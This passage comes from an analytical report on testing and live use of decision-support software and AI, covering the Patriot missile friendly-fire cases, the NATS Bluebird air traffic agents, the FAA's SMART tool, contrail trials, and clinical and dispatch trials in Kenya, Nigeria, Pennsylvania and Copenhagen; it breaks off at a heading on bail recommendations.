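The Patriot missile system is a well-documented case in which operations differed badly from tests. This American air defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which goes beyond decision support. In both modes, the crew must judge whether the software has classified an object correctly.

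*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces part of the trouble to Patriot's origins. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years and led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents of 2003. An engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where radar shows more objects and they are harder to tell apart.

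According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot's tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included a few flights in which it intercepted aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated aircraft tracks. Many of the friendly flights in the war that followed had features absent from both the live and the simulated tests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, put the number of friendly flights at 41,000 in 30 days, compared with nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had potentially millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

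Assume, for illustration, that there were 500 simulated tracks and that Patriot classified them all correctly. The upper bound on its error rate would be 3/500, or 0.6%, which over 41,000 flights would allow for 246 misidentified aircraft. Patriot in fact shot down two, or one for every 20,500 flights. At that rate, a test with 500 flights would have had about a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and testers would have needed about 61,000 realistic flights for a 95% chance. (Two events are too few to fix the rate precisely, and some flights were much more exposed than others.)

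The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the Tornado descended, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired, killing both men on board. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

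The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. Hawley writes that by then commanders were keeping the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired at once, and its interceptor hit the F/A-18. The standby rule was a sensible response to the first accident, but nobody seems to have checked how it would interact with the automatic mode.

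The British inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that crews were taught to trust it, and added that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic procedure. In 2003, however, friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate produces a noticeable share of false targets, and two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

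Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. Patriot's reported success in the 1991 Gulf War had led to complacency, and the Army then cut training and staffed the system with less experienced operators. Crews learned "rote drills" instead of how to question an odd result. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Razin and Alexander think the operators in both cases had enough time to recognise the mistake, but agree that their training had taught them not to look for one.

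The tests were too small to measure a rare failure, but better tests alone might not have saved the aircraft. The British inquiry also named overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, missing communications equipment, missing identification codes and poorly planned flight routes. The Army had also neglected weaknesses that it knew about. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

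After the accidents, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to query the software's classifications. Hawley reports that the same kinds of error still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when operators met unscripted situations they had not trained for. An ambulance service could apply that lesson by having someone outside the project write some of its simulated calls and keeping those calls secret from the developer and the dispatchers until the test begins.

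## Air traffic control: from simulator to live operations

Project Bluebird, a British research programme, is developing AI agents, programs that tell simulated aircraft when to climb, descend or turn. It tests them on exercises they have not practised on. NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, runs the programme with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. An agent that controls traffic by itself goes beyond decision support, but a NATS engineer told Karp and Iannotta (*Aerospace America*) that it could become a decision support tool in the medium term.

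Controllers' current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts between aircraft, but do not suggest what to do about them (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*).

### Why the twin deals in probabilities

The agents practise in a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages above about 19,500 feet. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which was built with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

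Real aircraft do not follow a predicted path exactly. A controller does not know an aircraft's weight, the wind at its height or how quickly the pilot will respond. Suppose an aircraft must climb 4,000 feet in the three minutes before its path crosses another's. At 1,500 feet a minute it gains 4,500 feet, which is enough, but at 1,200 it gains only 3,600. If the simulated aircraft always climbed at 1,500 feet a minute, an agent would learn that this plan is safe, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

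The twin therefore varies the aircraft's behaviour. It starts from a standard model that calculates climbs and descents from the physics of each aircraft type, but replaces the model's fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn at random from patterns in past flights. The same instruction produces a slightly different path each time, while the physics rules out impossible paths.

Pepper and colleagues compared the twin with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's single most likely prediction missed the rate of descent by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. Descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. Aircraft less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally must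 be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so even the twin's prediction is not accurate enough for an agent to rely on a single path.

### Checking the twin against the training college

The twin also contains a copy of the simulator exercises at NATS's training college. To check the copy, the researchers took logs of trainees' exercises, gave the simulated aircraft the same instructions at the same moments, and measured every six seconds how far each aircraft was from its logged position. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, because they thought smaller errors would hardly change which aircraft came into conflict.

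Average errors were well below both limits in all 31 practice exercises. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within both limits, and the researchers checked by hand that the others did not create or remove a conflict.

The limits are half the minimum separation, which is loose because two aircraft's errors can add up. If each strayed 2.5 miles in opposite directions, the distance between them would change by 5 miles, the entire horizontal minimum. That should be rare, since horizontal errors in the exam exercises averaged 0.17 to 0.26 miles. A bigger limitation is that this check compares one simulator with another. It is good evidence that the agents sat the same exam as the trainees, but not that the exam resembles busy live traffic over London.

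In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to assure the digital twin for its intended use, but they do not yet claim to have assured it. The twin represents the lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, and users have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

### The trainee controllers' exam

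New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional airspace, and instructors grade the trainees in six areas. Carvell and colleagues adapted the exam for software agents and kept four of the six areas. They left out communication because the agents send instructions digitally, and human factors because the agents have no attitude to training.

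Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports and gave a final grade in each of four areas. A candidate passes only with a satisfactory grade in all four.

The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety requirements.

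| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: keeping aircraft reliably apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling: giving effective, timely instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning: allowing for future traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination: handing aircraft over as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

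Neither agent passed. In the comments that Carvell and colleagues quote, the examiners recorded no case of two aircraft coming closer than the minimum, so a program that counted only such cases would have given both agents full marks for safety. But trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means that aircraft will stay apart even if no further instruction reaches them, and the safety grades reflect failures to do this. For example, a controller ensures separation by stopping a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another, but not by letting it continue and planning to turn it later, because the radio might fail first. The examiners found six failures of this kind by Hawk, plus one unsafe instruction.

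The written comments also helped the developers. In January, examiners noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft left the airspace at the wrong height. The developers revised Hawk's rules, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. But both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

The grades also depend on the examiners' judgement. To measure agreement, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This agreement seems moderate, although the researchers call it strong, and another instructor could well have graded a single run differently. The instructors were at least as consistent when scoring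 agents as when scoring trainees.

An agent that passed this exam could still be a poor adviser. No controller takes part in the exam, so it cannot measure reliance, such as whether a controller would accept a bad instruction or reject a good one. The twin could be used to test this, since it lets controllers inspect an agent's plans, take over an aircraft or handle neighbouring airspace while the agent works.

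### A failure put down to processing power

Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, described an early failure in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview in an industry magazine. One agent, which he did not name, had to work in real time because an instructor was watching. The team therefore limited how far ahead it could plan. It then responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and failed. Cannon concluded that the underlying design was sound and that "the real issue was processing power". The team would improve the code and enter the agent again. (He calls the exam a "live trial", though it involved no real aircraft.)

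This explanation is plausible, and the team could test it by slowing the simulation down, letting the unchanged agent plan as far ahead as it was designed to, and showing examiners a recording at normal speed. The published results do not settle the matter, because the only agent with a second set of grades is Hawk, and its developers had changed its logic. More computing power would not necessarily make an agent ensure separation. Whatever the cause, an agent that is too slow is not ready, because a controller cannot use even a good plan if it arrives too late.

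A newer agent, Mallard, deals more directly with the examiners' complaint about safety. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it to simulate every plan before acting on it, including with changed winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). It picks from a list of manoeuvres that controllers already use, so it can show which conflict an instruction is meant to solve. But Mallard relies on aircraft following fixed lanes, and so far its developers have tried it only in simplified scenarios.

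### The planned shadow trial

The next stage was to be a shadow trial in 2026. An agent would receive live data on real flights and send instructions to copies of those flights in the digital twin, while human controllers at Swanwick in England directed the actual aircraft. Researchers would then compare the agent with the controllers.

Data would flow only one way, out of the operations room to NATS servers and from there to a commercial cloud service where the researchers work. "There's no way in," Cannon told Karp and Iannotta. The arrangement has to meet British cybersecurity standards for critical national infrastructure. It would also prevent a faulty agent from sending an instruction to a real aircraft.

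This trial would be harder to score than the Toronto trial of the kidney model, because no real aircraft follows the agent's instructions. As in the ambulance example, the twin departs from reality once the agent decides differently, and with aircraft this happens quickly. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 15 nautical miles in two minutes. If the agent turns the simulated aircraft 30 degrees away from the real course, the two are nearly 8 nautical miles apart after two minutes.

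The surrounding traffic causes another difficulty, because aircraft outside the agent's airspace in the twin repeat what the real ones do. Their controllers are responding to the real flight, so they will not make room for its simulated copy if it arrives three minutes early. Researchers would have to work out whether a resulting conflict was the agent's fault or came from the way the trial was set up.

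It is unclear whether the trial has taken place. NATS had expected the equipment to be ready by Easter 2025. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said the handling of live one-way data was under development, but Pepper and colleagues described a live feed that same month that already reproduced current traffic. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The most advanced test with working controllers that the project has described used recorded traffic. An agent directed flights in one layer of airspace over London while controllers directed those in the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures.

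### From Washington to the whole country in seven weeks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has moved much faster with a different kind of software. Its SMART system, built by Air Space Intelligence, predicts congestion and recommends changes to routes and schedules, but does not keep aircraft apart. It went into use at three airports around Washington on 21 September 2026, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

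The SMART software combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington check each recommendation before it goes to a local facility, where controllers decide whether to accept it. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 of its en route control centres.

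The FAA has a reasonable argument for moving quickly, because a poor route recommendation will usually waste time or fuel, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that he was not worried about the software going rogue because controllers keep that responsibility. He called it "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the company's earlier product, already in live use, suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who make the decision, and that the airline credits it with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year. But an airline dispatcher plans only one company's flights, whereas advice to the FAA can shift traffic from many airlines into the same airspace.

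There is little published evidence from Washington. The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, compared with more than 45,000 nationwide. The figures do not include how many recommendations the specialists or controllers rejected, or how many of those rejections were right. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. Even if all 180 changes went smoothly, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.7% at 95% confidence.

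Having two groups check the advice should help, but only if the second group does not assume the first has already found any mistakes. A controller who knows specialists in Washington have approved a route has less reason to question it, and the specialists may not know what is happening in that controller's airspace. The FAA could find out whether controllers make this assumption by recording how often they reject approved recommendations, and why.

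The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told NPR that it had not been involved in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not judge its effect on the workforce. In October, members of Congress wrote in a letter from Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026) that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They said several sources had told them that frontline staff had only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter killed 67 people in January 2025.

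Rose (2026) notes in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the launch came as public anxiety about AI was rising. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy responded to one common fear by promising that AI will not replace controllers. Two weeks after the national launch, lawmakers were still asking how the FAA had tested the software and trained the people who use it, according to Ryan (2026) in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. Duffy's promise does not answer those questions. The FAA may have tested the software thoroughly, but it has not published the tests, so outsiders cannot judge them.

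### Small changes of altitude over the Atlantic

Operation Blue Skies is a time-limited trial of AI in live air traffic control. Contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft, can trap heat, and they form only where the air is cold and humid enough. Google's AI forecasts where that will be. Aircraft can often avoid these areas by flying slightly higher or lower. Controllers already instruct aircraft to change altitude every day, so the AI needs no new form of control over them.

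The £5 million programme will run for 30 months, with trials over two winters in the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, which NATS controls (University of Cambridge, *Operation Blue Skies takes off*, 2026). The trials will involve hundreds of flights (ABC News, *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths*, 2026). The first winter has just begun, so there are no results yet.

A wrong contrail forecast wastes some fuel or leaves a contrail in the sky, and controllers can refuse a change that would bring aircraft too close together. The benefit is harder to establish, because an aircraft that descends and leaves no contrail might not have left one at its original altitude either. To measure the effect, researchers need to compare these flights with similar ones that the AI also flagged but that kept their altitude, ideally chosen at random. They should also record which changes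 controllers refused. If controllers mostly refuse them when traffic is heavy, a result based only on the flights that changed altitude would overstate what the method could achieve on a busy night.

SMART and Blue Skies both leave people to keep aircraft apart, which is why they could reach live operations before Bluebird's agents. The two differ in what their deployers can learn. Blue Skies has two limited periods, and after each one the partners can examine the results and stop. The FAA extended SMART to the whole country within weeks, and so gave up the simplest comparison available, between centres with the software and similar centres still waiting for it.

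### European guidance on levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published draft guidance that classifies AI by how much it does. In Keane and colleagues' summary, Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works with them as a team, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation that runs with partial or no supervision. They place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3 because the agents choose and carry out actions that a person can override. The twin would arguably count as Level 1A, "human augmentation", when it only shows a controller where an instruction would take an aircraft. SMART and the contrail forecasts also look like Level 1, since people decide whether to act on them.

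Developers have to demonstrate different things depending on the software's level and who will use it. The guidance covers explanation, safety, security and ethics as well as accuracy. The level also affects what controllers need to know and do. A controller using a Level 1 aid needs enough information to judge its suggestions. A controller working with a Level 2 agent also needs to know which aircraft the agent is handling and what it will do next. A supervisor of Level 3 automation may have to take over traffic that the software has arranged, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

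Bluebird has not yet addressed most of these questions. Keane and colleagues left explanation, safety, security and ethics out of their framework because they were assessing the accuracy of a research tool, not seeking approval for live use. They expect the rules of the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, to resemble EASA's.

EASA followed its guidance with a proposal for formal rules in 2025. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the guidance in this field as incomplete and changing rapidly. Pepper and colleagues add that no comprehensive framework exists for approving digital twins in air traffic management, and that it is unclear whether a regulator should assess a twin and its agents separately or together. There is a good case for assessing them together. An agent trained for thousands of simulated hours may have learned behaviour that works only because of a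 small error in the twin, and a test in the same twin will not reveal the problem because the behaviour will work there too.

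## What trials in live use have found

Few results from live use in air traffic control have been published so far, so the best evidence on how operators act on advice comes from studies of clinics, a dispatch centre, a court and a child-protection hotline. Most of these studies found that advice changed what operators wrote or decided, but few found that it changed what happened to people afterwards.

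### One clinic aid, tested twice

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most of the patients. In 2024 it gave them a language-model aid, but they had to click a button to consult it and did so in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell that they can open, or a red warning that they must acknowledge before continuing. They can then keep or change the plan.

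From January to April 2025, Penda switched the aid on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the aid, checked the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the aid and 49% with it, so the aid prevented a treatment error in roughly one of every 14 visits.

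This result also depended on coaching and feedback for clinicians. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the aid left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users to coach the others and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the aid and stayed at 40% without it.

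The study therefore measured the aid together with a campaign to make people use it. A clinician whose managers track red warnings also has a reason to clear them, whether or not the warnings are right. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with about 21% of those that ended with a green tick. Red warnings were informative, but the reviewers saw no serious mistake in the diagnosis in more than half of the visits that ended with one.

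Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the aid said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A second trial, which focused on patient outcomes, began on 22 April, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the aid and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem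 such as a missed diagnosis. Independent physicians, who also did not know the assignments, decided which events counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with the aid (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant.

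### How adjustment can reverse a result

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

The most likely reason it drops to 0.77 is that the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with the aid but under 9% of those without it. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, an aid can help at every clinic and still look harmful in the total, as in this invented example:

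| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 in 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Total | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The adjusted analysis mostly compares patients at the same clinic. It also allows for differences between individual officers, so one busy officer with many failures has less influence than in the raw total. The idea that clinic mix caused the reversal is an inference, but it fits the trial's estimates for each clinic, which favoured the aid at 14 of the 16. Those estimates were very imprecise. At one clinic, for example, only 24 patients saw an officer without the aid.

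The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 means that the odds of failure with the aid could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. In a related analysis, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the trial's patients were typical, the range would run from 5,200 fewer failures a year to 400 more. The trial was too small to show where in that range the true effect lies.

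The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. With the same planning assumptions, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, the number could exceed 100,000, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the same article, Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering". Fourteen patients with the aid and 17 without it died or went into hospital, but this offers limited reassurance because a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

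Some features of the trial may have hidden part of a real benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same buildings and could swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the aid. The earlier study, which gave about half of Penda's clinicians the aid for 11 weeks, may matter more. Those clinicians learned to avoid triggering red warnings, and the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial assigned clinicians afresh, many in its control group had recently learned from using the aid.

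### Red warnings and half-followed advice

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the aid's outputs that carried red alerts. It rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

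Only 232 clinicians ignored the advice altogether, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed it fully or in part. Since only 195 followed it fully, at least 289 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed part of it. A clinician might, for example, order the suggested test but keep the unsuitable drug. A log that recorded only whether staff accepted or dismissed each alert would not show these partial responses.

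Some of the clinicians may have been right, since they had met the patients and knew what the pharmacy had in stock, while the panel judged from written records. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of red warnings about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting too much to keep tablets down. It is also unclear what clinicians without the aid would have done in the same 1,000 situations, because the later trial switched the software off for its comparison group instead of running it silently, as the earlier study had.

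Two patients in the earlier study died after the software had recommended further checks. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software issued several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the software was hidden from clinicians. During the visit, it had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The reviewers thought that correct use of the aid might have prevented both deaths, but two cases are too few to show how often it would prevent one.

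### Better notes or better care

Both Kenyan studies found that clinicians wrote better medical notes with the aid. In the trial, the odds that reviewers approved of the recorded treatment plan were 1.71 times as high when clinicians had it. Better notes are useful in themselves if another clinician sees the patient next, but they do not always mean better care. For example, a clinician who asked about allergies but did not write down the answer can improve the note just by adding it.

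There are several reasons for caution about the first study's results. By its end, clinicians with the aid were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. Pairs of physicians who read the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The apparent reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have scored notes higher because clinicians had edited them to pass a language model's checks.

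In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

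Across 660 visits, the workers changed the prescription in 54% of their plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the advice had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. But the physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Fewer plans left out a drug the patient needed (a drop of 2.5 points from 38.3%), but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

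Three academic physicians who read the notes but never met the patients saw more benefit from the advice. They found errors in a smaller share of the plans for 59 patients after the advice, a drop of 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who treated those patients saw a drop of only 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The researchers chose these patients partly because the treating physicians saw serious problems or large changes in the plans, so the figures do not describe patients in general.

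Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave the revised plans more credit for treating it. They had more training and may have recognised a long-term danger that the treating physicians underrated. The treating physicians had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study does not show which group was right.

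Laboratory results provided a check independent of anyone's opinion. After the advice, workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money, and one that was positive. In that last case, the model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before giving the drug, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

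Workers in Kano knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. They may have accepted suggestions more casually than they would in ordinary work, or followed protocols more carefully because researchers were watching. The study therefore shows how the advice changed the plans, but cannot show its effect on patients.

The Kenyan trial also found little change in real prescribing. Correct use of antibiotics for fever did not differ clearly between the groups (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), and neither did starting treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about four cents. The Nigerian result is a reason to doubt ratings of notes, but it does not prove that the better notes in Kenya made no difference to treatment, because the interval for antibiotic use is too wide to rule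 out a useful improvement.

### Telling good advice from bad

Because the Nigerian workers wrote a plan before seeing the advice, Abaluck and colleagues could examine which suggestions they took. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away, while the rest did neither. (The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to sort them.) Workers followed about a third of the suggestions and chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than chance. The published counts also allow a comparison by type of suggestion:

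| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| General advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

The workers clearly told good suggestions from bad when these concerned drugs or general advice, but hardly did so for tests. The overall figures understate how discerning they were, because many of the helpful suggestions concerned the patient's history or examination, and workers seldom followed suggestions of that type, good or bad. Showing staff how often each test comes back positive might help them judge suggestions about tests.

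Physicians also make mistakes, so the physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Poor information from the health workers explains only part of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the physicians' own observations of the patients, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful suggestion per patient.

Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled some faulty advice better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and since 2016 software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, which made some scores too high and others too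 low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Hotline workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they opened or continued a case much more often if the score should have been higher. The hotline workers had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score did not reflect.

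It probably helped that workers could still open the records the software used to calculate the score, that those records were correct, and that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. A newcomer trained with the score on the screen might check less, but nobody has tested this.

Workers still followed 57% of the mistaken labels, although many of those cases may have deserved investigation for other reasons. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the software would have shown with correct inputs, whether or not it matched the child's actual risk. After the software was introduced, the share of highest-risk cases investigated rose from 58% to 71%, yet workers investigated such cases about equally often whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. If the displayed score had caused the whole rise, the rise should have been smaller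 where the score was too low, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Even so, this evidence comes from experienced staff making real decisions, unlike that from most vignette experiments on automation bias. It also concerns a kind of error that researchers could not ethically introduce on purpose in a live service.

### An alert for what dispatchers mostly knew

In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the software's alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it was hidden from them. Blomberg and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.15). An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with the alert to 6.8 points better.

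The trial had little chance of finding the improvement it was designed to detect. The researchers had planned for an improvement of about 10 percentage points, because the software had beaten dispatchers by that much in an earlier study. But only calls that the software had flagged could enter the trial, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls unaided. Even if they had followed every alert, the improvement would have been only 9.5 points. The software's lead across all calls didn't show how little room there was for improvement, because the arrests it could flag were mostly ones that dispatchers would also recognise.

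A few seconds matter in a cardiac arrest, and on average the software raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. Showing them the alert made little difference to their speed. Dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it was raised, compared with 22 seconds for those whose alert the trial hid. They began instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls when the alert was shown and 62% when it was hidden, again without a significant difference. Dispatchers seem to have continued with their usual questions until they were satisfied that it was an arrest.

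Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, because most were false and came without reasons that a dispatcher could check. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that they should have trained dispatchers more, and acknowledge that contamination may have improved recognition on the calls without alerts. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because every dispatcher had the same display and training and handled both kinds of call.

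The software was about as accurate on live calls as on old recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.0% compared with 84.1%. Aids often fail because they are less accurate in live use, but that does not explain this trial's result. If the service wants a different result, cutting false alarms or finding out which arrests dispatchers miss would probably be more useful than further work on sensitivity.

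### Bail recommendations that changed decisions

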